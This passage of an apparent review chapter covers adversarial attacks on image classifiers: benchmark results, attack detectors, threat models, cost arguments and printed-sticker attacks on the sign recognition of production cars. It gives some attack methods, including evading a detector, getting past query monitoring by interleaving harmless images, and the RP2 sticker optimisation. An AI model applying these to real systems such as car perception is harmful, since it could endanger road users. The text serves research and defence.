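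This suggests adding a training penalty for large changes in the scores under attack. The team tested the penalty with more than 100 combinations of attacks. For a sequence of ℓ2, pixel-moving and colour attacks, they report that it raised the share of images classified correctly under all three by 5.48%, compared with updating the model without it.

The formula also shows why preparing for unknown attacks is hard. Training can shrink the term for an attack that the developer knows, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the term for an unknown attack will shrink too, so a new attack may still change the scores a lot. In practice, the penalty can still help. A CIFAR-10 network trained with it against ℓ2 attacks alone also became more resistant to a pixel-moving attack that wasn't used in training.

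### Other images

CIFAR-100 allows a fairly clean comparison because its photographs are the same size as CIFAR-10's and the attack budget is also 8/255. It has 100 classes instead of ten, and a tenth as many training photographs per class. The model that leads under AutoAttack in Bunzel's comparison classifies 75.13% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images correctly and 44.78% of attacked ones, or 42.25% after the adaptive evaluation. By that last figure, attacks succeed on about 44% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. The share is about 22% for the corresponding CIFAR-10 model, so finer classes with fewer examples of each were enough to double it.

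On ImageNet, the leading model has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. These figures are higher than CIFAR-100's, but the robust accuracies aren't comparable because the ImageNet budget is only 4/255 per colour value, half the CIFAR budget. The largest permitted change to the whole picture is nevertheless bigger on ImageNet, with a straight-line length of about 6.1 compared with 1.74 on CIFAR-10, because an ImageNet picture has about 49 times as many values. There is no obvious way to convert between budgets at different resolutions. The ImageNet leader also uses MeanSparse, the component whose CIFAR scores fell under adaptive attack, so its AutoAttack figure deserves some caution.

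These comparisons change several things at once. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) tried to separate the effect of the images from that of the task. They started with CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Networks trained on digits are usually harder to fool, but this could be because the images are simpler or because digits are easier to tell apart than animals and vehicles.

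The team enlarged the digits to 32 by 32 pixels and blended each with a CIFAR-10 photograph, giving both equal weight:

$$\text{blended image} = 0.5 \times \text{digit} + 0.5 \times \text{photograph}.$$

They drew new pairs throughout training, so a network couldn't learn that a certain digit went with a certain object. Some networks learned to name the digit in the blended image, and others learned to name the object. Both groups saw the same kind of picture, and only the question differed. The researchers trained 20 networks of each type from matched starting points and attacked them with the one-step FGSM at budgets from 0 to 0.3. Their robustness score was

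$$R = \frac{1}{0.3\,f(0)}\int_0^{0.3} f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon,$$

where $f(\varepsilon)$ is the accuracy at budget ε. Dividing by the clean accuracy $f(0)$ keeps a network from looking robust merely because it started with a higher accuracy. If attacks have no effect, $R$ is 1, and the faster accuracy falls, the closer $R$ gets to 0. The average scores of the fully trained ResNet-50 networks were:

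| | Naming digits | Naming objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.572 | 0.139 |
| Blended images | 0.296 | 0.084 |

On the blended images, networks that classified digits scored more than three times as high as those that classified objects, so the task affects the score even when the images are alike. The images also affect it, since blending lowered the score for both tasks. Two other types of network showed the same pattern.

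The effect of the task is the more convincing result, because some of the drop from 0.572 to 0.296 may come from lost contrast and not from the more complicated background. Blending halves the contrast of the digit, which makes any given perturbation twice as large relative to it. The networks also had no defence, and the attack was weak by current standards, so the numbers can't be used to predict how an adversarially trained model would behave. But Kunhardt and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ding and others, which found that changing the distribution of images while preserving their meaning could greatly alter robustness even after adversarial training.

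A system's pictures can change after testing, for instance because of a new camera or different lighting. Robust accuracy on the new pictures can't be higher than clean accuracy on them, and it may fall by more than clean accuracy does. Measuring it requires running the attack again on the new pictures.

### Are the benchmark's attacks too easy to spot?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so heavily that a simple filter would detect the attack, and that results on small images don't generalise to larger ones.

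Their detector splits each colour channel into spatial frequencies, from broad gradients to fine grain. A standard statistical classifier then learns which frequency patterns indicate an attack. The team counted an attack as successful only if it fooled both the image classifier and the detector.

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the undefended network on every image, but the best version of the detector that used only the input images caught all the attacks. Two older attacks that search for very small changes often evaded this detector. It missed 42.67% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which also fooled the network every time, and 53.33% of those from DeepFool.

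A detector that catches every attack may also flag too many unaltered images. Lorenz and colleagues report F1 scores, which reflect both missed attacks and false alarms. If the test used equal numbers of attacked and unaltered images, as seems likely from the figures, the same detector wrongly flagged about 8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, it missed 11% of those attacked with AutoAttack and flagged roughly a third of the unaltered ones, which would make it useless in most applications.

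The evidence on resolution is mixed. When the ImageNet images went from 32 to 64 pixels wide, the detector missed 4.33% of attacks instead of 11%, but its implied false alarm rate rose from about 34% to 39%. A simpler version improved on both measures, so resolution probably has some effect. Another version, which used the network's internal layers, was almost perfect on ImageNet at both sizes. For the detector that used only the input images, switching from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet at the same resolution made a bigger difference than doubling the width of the ImageNet images.

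The obvious reply is that an attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it too. AutoAttack searches for any harmful change within the budget and makes no attempt to hide it. If $g$ is the detector's estimate that an image has been attacked, the attacker can instead look for a change δ that maximises

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) - \lambda\, g(x+\delta),$$

where $L$ is the image classifier's loss and λ sets how much weight to give to staying hidden. Some versions of the detector provide a gradient for this search directly. For the others, the attacker could use a smooth substitute, much as evaluators did with MeanSparse. The two older attacks already got past the detector about half the time without even trying to.

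Nobody in this experiment tried to fool the detector, so its low miss rates give an upper bound on security, as an AutoAttack score does. The detector was also tested only on attacks against undefended networks. Against the most robust CIFAR-10 models, an attack sometimes has to change what the picture shows, and its traces may look quite different. Lorenz and colleagues are right that a deployed system may include a filter, and that a benchmark without one leaves out part of the defence. A fair test of such a system would attack the filter and the image classifier together.

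### Other tasks

Developers usually build an image classifier by fine-tuning, which means taking a network already trained on a large, general set of images and training it further on their own. It would help them if the network's robustness survived fine-tuning.

Kunhardt and colleagues ran a small test of whether robustness carries over between datasets by training networks on CIFAR-10 and then on digits, or in the reverse order. ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 first scored 0.569 for robustness on digits, almost the same as the 0.572 of networks trained only on digits. Those trained on digits first scored 0.115 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.139 for networks trained only on CIFAR-10. The final dataset and task affected robustness far more than the earlier training did. In the other two types of network, earlier training sometimes raised robustness and sometimes lowered it, but the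 effects were small.

None of those networks was robust to begin with, so the experiment doesn't measure how much robustness adversarially trained features would retain. In the 2025 work on updates, the model lost some of its earlier robustness even though the images and classes stayed the same and the later training still included attacks. There is even less reason to expect robustness to last when a network is fine-tuned on new classes without attacks. A developer who starts from a robust network therefore needs to measure robustness again after fine-tuning, and probably needs to include attacks in that training.

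Some tasks also require a different definition of success. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence level. An attacker can make it assign the wrong class, as in a classification attack, but can also make it miss an object, invent one or put the box in the wrong place. Evaluators usually count a detection as correct if the class is right and the predicted box's overlap with the true one is at least half the total area the two boxes cover, so robust accuracy has no direct equivalent in object detection.

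Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so a single perturbation has to change thousands of predictions at once. An attack that simply adds up the loss over all pixels can keep raising the loss on pixels that are already wrong instead of changing others. Pixel accuracy can also hide a successful attack. If an attack makes the network label a 200-pixel object as background in a 10,000-pixel image, the network still labels 98% of the pixels correctly. Evaluators therefore divide the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area, separately for each class, which gives the missing object a score of zero.

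### What does carry over

The tools for attacking CIFAR-10 classifiers carry over to other threats much better than the robustness scores do. Kaufmann and colleagues built all their attacks around the projected gradient descent that researchers use on CIFAR-10. They write the altered image as $x_{\text{adv}} = A(x, \delta)$, where $x$ is the original image, the function $A$ might draw snowflakes or warp the picture, and $\delta$ holds the settings the attacker can adjust. The search then changes $\delta$ instead of the pixels. Someone who can describe a threat as a smooth function of this kind can reuse the existing software and only has to write $A$.

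Adversarial training transfers in the same way. It works on ImageNet as well as on CIFAR-10, and a developer can train against warping or snow by using those attacks in the inner step. But this protects mainly against the attacks included in training, and the developer has to repeat the training.

Training advice carries over less reliably. On CIFAR-10, larger networks and more synthetic images helped raise the ℓ∞ record. *MultiRobustBench* trained networks of four sizes, and the two smaller ones generally resisted the full range of attacks better than the two larger ones. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average score across attacks but made little difference to the worst case.

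Croce and colleagues published more than 80 robust models so that others could build on them and test new attacks. Before that, researchers often tried new ℓ∞ attacks on the same few public networks, and some attacks may have become too closely tailored to those networks. A large public collection makes it easier to check that an attack works in general. Developers can also use the models as a starting point for their own networks, but they still have to measure robustness on their own images and against the attacks they expect.

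## Who would attack a deployed model, and how?

To test a model against the attacks they expect, developers first have to work out who would want to attack it and what those people could do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match without permission and has to get past software that looks for copies. The threat model for that case is very different from the one used for the CIFAR-10 ranking.

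| Part of the threat model | CIFAR-10 ranking | Pirated boxing match |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong class | The software fails to recognise the match |
| Knowledge | Everything about the model | Probably little beyond the fact that the software exists |
| Access | The exact pixel values | Any video, through an ordinary account |
| Permitted changes | At most 8/255 per colour value | Anything that viewers will put up with |
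| Number of tries | Set by the attack software, with no penalty for failure | Until the site closes the account |
| Cost | Not counted | Time, and the risk of prosecution |
| Other safeguards | None | User reports, moderators, account bans |

Gilmer and colleagues describe the streamer's goal and the changes that viewers tolerate, such as cropping the picture or filming a television screen. The rest of that column is guesswork, and a developer would have to replace it with facts about the particular site.

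Some attackers can use any error, while others need a specific one. Someone trying to enter a building as a particular employee, for example, needs the camera to mistake him for that employee. It also matters who moves first. A defender who sees the attack first can collect examples and retrain, as happens with email spam. On the benchmark, the defender finishes the model first, and the attacker then studies it.

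### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues sort the changes an attacker may make into five levels, from the most restricted to the least:

- **Indistinguishable:** nobody can tell the altered input from the original.
- **Content-preserving:** the change may be obvious, but the content has to survive, as in the boxing match.
- **Non-suspicious:** the attacker can use any input that looks normal to an onlooker. An example is a banned visitor who wears a disguise to get past both a face recognition camera and the guards.
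- **Content-constrained:** the attacker can build any input that does a certain job, such as an email that advertises something or a malicious program that still runs.
- **Unconstrained:** anything goes, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face.

The CIFAR-10 rules come closest to the indistinguishable level. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers with such rules, but they couldn't find one real product whose attackers would need an indistinguishable change. An attacker may well prefer a change that nobody notices, because it is easier to deny and may work for longer, but he can switch to a visible one if it fails. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask anyone who claims to improve security to name at least one real system where the chosen rules make sense.

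Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a network that Madry's team had trained to recognise handwritten digits. At the time, nobody had broken this network within its ℓ∞ budget. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the budget and changed only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, and the network got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the network. This took a median of six tries and required no knowledge of the model.

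An attacker may only have to submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The top-ranked robust network on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 632 of 10,000 unaltered images, so the attack takes about 16 tries on average. It takes about 200 against the best ordinary network, which is 99.50% accurate.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with the emphasis on how many errors a model makes. He argues that for security it matters more whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. A single gradient step produces an error in most undefended networks almost every time, so it is much more useful to an attacker than a photograph that the model happens to misclassify. Which consideration matters more depends on whether the attacker can choose among many pictures or needs the model to misclassify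 a particular one.

### Removing the stop sign

Suppose an attacker wants to make self-driving cars crash at a certain junction by tampering with the stop sign. To do this with a subtle change, he has to obtain the cars' model or train a substitute, compute a pattern that works at many distances and in different light, print it, attach it to the sign, and hope it still works on the real cars.

An attacker can knock a road sign over, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and a camera can't read a sign that is lying face down. He could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of another sign. If he wants to cause one crash soon, any of these is a better choice than adding a subtle adversarial pattern to the sign.

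The subtle pattern might stay up longer, though. If it fools, say, 20% of passing cars and the fallen sign affects all of them, the pattern has to last more than five times as long to affect more cars. A road crew could replace a fallen sign quickly, so a patient attacker might prefer something that people overlook. But even then, the attacker has no reason to keep the pattern within 8/255, because drivers are used to seeing stickers and scratches on signs.

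Designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs, since wind blows signs over and some junctions never had one. The same precautions help when the classifier misses a sign that is there. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that a car would benefit from a classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads ordinary signs more often.

### What attackers do in practice

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looks for adversarial examples in the records of a commercial phishing detector. The detector uses image classifiers to find company logos and login forms on web pages that may be designed to steal passwords. In July 2022 its results were inconclusive for 9,174 pages, which were passed to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these pages before they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool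 the classifiers.

The attackers used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20, and left the name out on 16. The researchers saw little resemblance to attacks that use gradients, though they admit that nobody can tell for certain how an attacker made a page. Their sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so an attack that led it to classify a page as harmless with high confidence would never have reached an analyst.

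Attackers usually face more than one classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence against spam at Facebook. The outermost blocks automated activity, the second checks for fake or stolen accounts, and the third checks for unusual behaviour, such as acting faster than a normal user would. Only the last layer examines the content of a post, using the kind of model that researchers typically attack. Attackers often can't tell which layer stopped them, and those who send thousands of trial images in a short time may never get past the outermost one.

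Researchers who count an attacker's queries can still misjudge how much effort the attack took. In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them while the pages still looked the same. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team with 320 won, but its two members finished on the 42nd day, after waiting to see how their rivals did. The entrant with 608 queries worked alone and needed 12 days. The team with almost 10,000 had probably automated the work and spent little effort on it.

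Research rarely covers such details. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning and defences for it that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used image data, only 20% experimented on real systems, and 27% never mentioned costs.

Whether an attack is possible also depends on what a system's owner lets outsiders do. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024). They asked about six kinds of attack: corrupting the training data, planting a hidden trigger in a model, fooling a finished model, copying it, and two ways of extracting information about its training data. All six were possible in at least some of the respondents' systems, in the sense that outsiders had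 the access the attack requires, whether or not anyone had tried it.

About 11 people, or 4.1% of respondents, reported the access that a white-box attack needs to fool a finished model. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but kept the model private. When asked about query limits, 36.5% said they allowed no queries, about 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit. Eight of the published attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared use between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range.

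They conclude that researchers often assume too much access. This conclusion is fair for white-box attacks but less convincing for the number of queries, because a system without a limit also permits 1,000 queries. According to the combined replies, about 24% of the systems would allow that many.

The survey included people from the car industry (9.2%), healthcare (15.5%) and finance (4.8%), but it doesn't break down the access figures by industry, so the 4.1% may not hold for cars or scanners. Respondents could report only the kinds of access they knew about, so the true exposure may be higher.

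### When robust training is worth its price

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most applications may have no immediate need for robust models. They support this with a cost model, whose details come from the preprint by Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023). Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model and $z$ the accuracy lost through robust training. A share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. The two models cost the same when

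$$\underbrace{c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p}_{\text{ordinary model}} \;=\; \underbrace{c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)}_{\text{robust model}}$$

Suppose every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than other inputs, and both kinds of error are equally harmful. The equation then reduces to $z = pA$. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, the robust model's accuracy can be at most 0.95 points lower, so it has to reach 94.05%.

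The assumption about attacked inputs is too favourable to robust training. The leading CIFAR-10 network gets about 26% of attacked images wrong, compared with 6% of unaltered ones. If $r$ is the robust model's accuracy under attack, robust training pays only when

$$c_a\,p\,r \;>\; c_n\,(1-p)\,z.$$

If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold for the best CIFAR-10 networks is still 7.3%. If it does 100 times as much harm, as it might when a fraudster moves stolen money abroad, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, or roughly one input in 1,270.

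The result also depends on which attacks people use. If they knock over the sign or blur the logo, and this also fools the robust model, $r$ is close to zero and robust training isn't worthwhile, however common the attacks are. A developer therefore can't simply use a RobustBench score for $r$.

Robust training also takes more computing power. The preprint puts the increase at 100 to more than 1,000 times. That seems high for plain adversarial training, where a ten-step attack increases computation only about tenfold, although the record networks also use much more data. A company needs the extra computation each time it trains the model, but not each time the model makes a prediction, so it matters less if the model then makes millions of predictions.

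Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper controls for many systems. A company can require a credit card or security key before anyone can query the model, or retrain regularly so that old attacks stop working. It can also have people check a random sample of predictions to help estimate $p$. In China, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax system's face check and obtained $77 million with false invoices. According to Raff and colleagues, in-person registration would have been a better safeguard than face recognition.

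Such controls don't help much when the attacker has a copy of the software. Researchers studying the antivirus program Cylance found pieces of text that, when added to malicious files, got them past its detection model. A more robust model was one of the few practical remedies. The software in a car may be similarly exposed, because anyone can buy the car. Raff and colleagues also see a stronger case for robust models in governments, banks and companies whose models go into other firms' products. They expect the need to grow as companies block easier attacks and fooling the model becomes the easiest one left.

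### Should a test assume the worst?

That prediction is also a good argument for worst-case testing. We can't tell from the tricks phishers used in 2022 what they will do once those tricks stop working. Companies also don't always keep the details of their systems secret. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how a badly configured server exposed source code and credentials at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The email security firm Proofpoint attached its spam model's scores to the emails it scanned, and researchers used these scores to train a copy of the model and attack it. Attacks also require less expertise than they once did, because a free IBM toolbox runs the standard ones with a single command.

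A model that withstands an attacker who knows everything about it will also withstand one who knows less, provided both can make the same changes. This is a strong reason to test with full knowledge of the model, but it doesn't justify limiting the changes to 8/255, because a worst-case attacker would use whatever works. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may study attackers with perfect knowledge, but add that companies have limited budgets and reasonably deal with common threats first.

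Research on small changes to images can also be worthwhile when there is no attacker. Goodfellow and two colleagues originally meant it as an easily scored toy problem, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the solutions mostly haven't, and suggest presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning rather than security. Goodfellow still defends it as basic research that may help security later. Raff and colleagues agree that it has scientific value, since a model whose answer changes when an image is invisibly altered raises the question of what the model has learned.

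Eykholt and colleagues object that worst-case standards apply only to defences. Two of the group had helped create the stop-sign stickers that Gilmer and colleagues criticised as needlessly laborious. They argue that reviewers let attackers query an isolated model as often as they like, but expect a defence to be almost perfect and to work inside the model. All 31 defences against adversarial examples in IBM's toolbox either change the model or filter its inputs. None is designed to detect suspicious users, although most attacks need many similar queries.

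To test such monitoring, they ran Square Attack, which uses only a model's answers, against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Without monitoring, the attack succeeded in all 100 trials and needed about 72 queries on average. They then added Blacklight, a detector that compares each query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm if it nearly matches one of them. With Blacklight running, 13 attacks succeeded before the alarm went off, compared with 24 on a network without adversarial training, so the two defences worked better together than monitoring did alone.

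The attacker can respond by sending harmless pictures between rounds of the attack. With 35 rounds of harmless pictures between attack rounds, 23 attacks succeeded, and Eykholt and colleagues report that almost all did with more than 35. This makes the attack slower and more expensive, and an attacker who underestimates the detector's memory still gets caught. He could also spread the queries over many accounts, so the detector would have to compare different users' queries and might raise more false alarms. Monitoring can't stop someone who prepares the image on his own copy of the model and submits it once. Eykholt and colleagues concede that the model itself has to be robust in that case.

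## Do printed attacks fool the sign recognition of production cars?

Many new cars have a forward-facing camera and software that reads road signs from its pictures. The driver usually sees the result as a small STOP sign or speed limit on the dashboard. An attacker at the roadside can't query this software or edit the pictures it receives, so he can only change what is in front of the camera. One cheap way to do that is to put up a printed image.

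### What a printed attack has to survive

A printed attack has to work even as the camera's image of the sign changes. A sign that is 20 pixels wide at 30 metres is about 60 pixels wide at 10 metres, where the camera also sees it from a sharper angle. Sun and shade change its brightness, and printers get some colours slightly wrong. The attacker usually doesn't know which model the car runs, so a pattern designed against a substitute model has to fool the car's model too.

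Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, turned most of these obstacles into a calculation. Their method, RP2, which produced the stop-sign stickers that Gilmer and colleagues criticised, looks for a single pattern that fools a model in many different pictures of the same sign:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \lambda\,\|M\cdot\delta\|_p \;+\; \text{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\; J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

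Here $\delta$ is the pattern and $f$ is the classifier. The pictures $x_i$ are photographs of the sign from various distances and angles and in different light, plus copies that the researchers cropped or brightened. $T_i$ turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in picture $i$. The loss $J$ is low when the classifier gives $y^*$, the wrong answer the attacker wants. NPS, the non-printability score, rises when the pattern uses colours that a printer can't reproduce. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, discourages large changes but doesn't limit their size.

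The mask $M$ sets the firm limit. It is one wherever the attacker may print and zero everywhere else, so the attack is limited to an area of the sign's surface. In a 32 by 32 picture, stickers that cover a tenth of the image change about 100 pixels, perhaps from white to black, and leave more than 900 unchanged. The CIFAR-10 rules instead let the attacker change every pixel, but by at most 8 steps. An attacker couldn't do this on a road, because they don't control the scenery behind the sign and the camera may not register such faint changes.

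In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) also found that only fairly strong changes still fooled a classifier after they had resized and printed their signs. The usual norms for measuring changes were a poor guide to what people notice, so the team judged visibility by eye. They limited the changes to shades of grey, which can pass for wear or sun damage on a speed-limit sign.

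### From stickers to a real car

In their best-known test, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier misidentified the sign as the one they had chosen in 84.8% of the video frames. Stickers also fooled a second classifier in 87.5% of frames. The researchers had built both classifiers and knew exactly how they worked. Fortune's *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self Driving Cars* (2017) quotes their caveat that "this attack would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars".

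Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, gave a reason for that caveat. The classifiers received close crops of the sign, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. A car must first find the sign in a whole street scene, which requires an object detector. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the original images and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as they found ordinary ones.

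According to Lu and colleagues, close cropping removes much of the effect of distance and angle, so the stickers were tested under easier conditions than it seemed. Detectors also place their boxes imprecisely, so the pattern may appear in a slightly different part of the box each time. Lu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that could fool a detector, but they didn't claim that detectors were immune.

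Within two months, researchers had adapted the attack to object detectors. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) describes a version of RP2 designed for the YOLO detector, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) gives results for its successor, YOLO v2. Outdoors, the detector missed a stop sign covered by a printed poster in 72.5% of frames, and one with two rectangular stickers in 63.5%. The attack worked better indoors, where both figures were about 85%. Detectors can therefore be fooled too, but it took an attack designed for them.

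All of this still concerned models that researchers could download. Morgulis and colleagues, who worked at the car-electronics company Harman, wanted to fool the sign recognition of a real car about which they knew nothing. They went through these steps:

1. They trained classifiers on German speed-limit signs and used them to design about 1,500 altered signs, each meant to pass for a different speed limit.
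2. They showed the designs on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at several angles, and gave the photographs to a classifier that hadn't been used in the design.
3. They kept about 100 designs that fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views where it could read the unaltered sign.
4. They chose a smaller set by eye, printed it at full size, and drove the car past the signs on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h.

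About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and these worked on almost every lap. Some produced the wrong speed limit. Others made the recognition system freeze for about a minute. The researchers hadn't expected the freezes, but they counted them as successes.

The 40% applies to signs that had already survived heavy selection, so it isn't the success rate of an average altered sign. An attacker can select signs too, though, and needs only one that works. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure when the car ignored the altered sign, because ignoring a suspicious sign can be a sensible defence. But if the attacker wants the car to miss a stop sign, the attack has succeeded when the car ignores it.

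*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists attacks on sign recognition that use printed patterns, lasers, shadows or a sticker on the camera. Printed patterns have the longest record, and they are the ones researchers have tried on several production cars.

### Thirty attacks on four cars

The 2019 test involved only one car, so it did not show whether others would behave the same way. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four vehicle models from leading brands in the United States. They presented the work at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in early 2025.

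The team concentrated on hiding attacks, which try to stop the car from recognising a real sign. They chose three that had already worked in the physical world on models unknown to the attacker: RP2, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They designed each attack on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six printed attacks for each of two signs, a STOP sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. With four cars, there were 48 possible combinations, but the team tested 30, presumably because not every car recognises both signs.

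They ran each combination three times and watched the car's display. If it showed the correct sign, the attack had failed.

The attack failed all three times in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded all three times in the other two, which both involved the STOP sign and the same car, called C2 in the paper. The average success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with a mean of 51.6% in the papers that had introduced the attacks.

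The average supports the conclusion that attack success rates measured on research models can greatly overstate the danger to real cars. For example, the original FTE paper reported success against a commercial system, but Wang and colleagues found that this success didn't extend to other cars and signs.

Two attacks designed on other models, without any access to the car's software, hid a STOP sign from C2 every time. The attacks were usually less successful when researchers transferred them between academic models. A production system from a major brand can therefore be easier to fool than the models in research papers, and a driver has no way of knowing. The researchers told the companies but kept the cars anonymous. They published a list of five models, four of which they had tested.

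The headlines mostly reflected C2. UC Irvine (2025), where the team did the work, said in a press release that stickers can "confuse self-driving vehicles". The release's title refers to the "safety deficiencies" of consumer driverless vehicles, and its text includes a quotation about Waymo's 150,000 driverless rides a week, although the four cars were ordinary consumer models. The release doesn't mention that 28 of 30 combinations failed.

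But the 28 failures don't prove that the cars are robust either. The cars drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, past only two kinds of sign. An attack that works fairly often can also fail three times in a row, and a later section covers the statistics. The team tried six printed designs for a sign, while Morgulis and colleagues screened about 1,500 before printing any. An attacker who buys the car model he wants to fool can test as many designs on it as he likes.

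### Cars that remember signs

Part of the gap between research models and real cars may come from cars storing the signs they detect. When Wang and colleagues showed a car a STOP sign for one second, then hid it and waited 60 seconds, the car still had the sign in memory. In this behaviour, which they call spatial memorisation, the car stores a detected sign's type and location until it has finished reacting to the sign. Three of the four cars, C2, C3 and C4, worked this way.

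It makes sense for a car to remember a sign it has detected, since the sign can leave the camera's view or disappear behind a lorry before the car reaches it. Because of this memory, an attacker who wants to hide a real sign has to fool the car at every moment when it could detect and store the sign, while one who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once.

The conference slides give an example of an attack that always fails in the first half of the car's approach and always works in the second half. Its success rate over all video frames is 50%. If the attack is meant to hide a sign, it fails completely because the car has already stored the sign in the first half, but if it is meant to create a fake sign, it succeeds because the car stores the fake in the second half.

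More generally, let $p_i$ be the chance that the attack works at moment $i$, and let the car have $n$ moments in which it could store a sign. If the moments are independent of each other, then

$$P(\text{hide}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

For ten moments with the same chance of success at each, this gives:

| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Creating a fake sign |
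|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

An attack that works on 90% of single frames would hide a sign from such a car on only about one approach in three, while a fake sign that works on 10% of frames would appear on the dashboard on about two approaches in three.

The moments aren't independent. A pattern that fools the car at 15 metres will probably fool it at 14 metres, since the light and the angle have barely changed. In the extreme case, where the attack either works throughout the approach or not at all, a 90% chance per moment gives a 90% chance of success for both hiding and faking. Real cases should fall between this and the figures in the table. However dependent the moments are, hiding can't be easier than faking if the chances at each moment are the same.

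A hiding attack is also more likely to work on a faster car, which has fewer chances to store the sign before passing it. In the measure that Wang and colleagues derived, the car needs a minimum time $t$ to store a sign, and at speed $v$ it travels a distance of $v \times t$ in that time. If a car has ten chances to store the sign at 5 mph, it has only two over the same distance at 25 mph. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time would then succeed 35% of the time at 5 mph and 81% at 25 mph. This is a reason to interpret the 28 failures cautiously, because a slow approach gives a car with a memory the best chance of resisting a hiding attack.

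Designers can't simply remove the imbalance, because a stricter rule for storing signs would better protect the car from fakes but make it more likely to miss real signs. Suppose the car stored a sign only after detecting it at three moments in a row. With ten moments and a 50% chance of success at each, a fake sign would succeed about 51% of the time, down from 99.9%, while an attack that hides a real sign would succeed about 49% of the time, up from 0.1%.

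Wang and colleagues used their new measure to recalculate the success of the earlier hiding attacks. Even when the attacker knew the model completely, RP2 scored only 6.6% and FTE 5.2%, but SIB still reached 45.1%, so memorisation doesn't defeat every hiding attack. Attacks transferred to a model the attacker didn't know scored about 12.6%. The choice of measure could also change which research seemed worthwhile. One improvement to an attack raised its success by more than 20% under the old measure and by about 1% under the new one.

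Memorisation doesn't explain the cars' good results very well. C1 resisted every attack without memorising signs, while the only car that failed, C2, did memorise them. Memorisation can only help if the car detects the sign at some point, and the two successful attacks on C2 evidently prevented that for the whole approach. C1 may have had a better model, different training data or a better camera. Nobody outside the company can tell, and for the same reason these tests can't show whether adversarial training would have protected C2.

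### Posters that pass for signs

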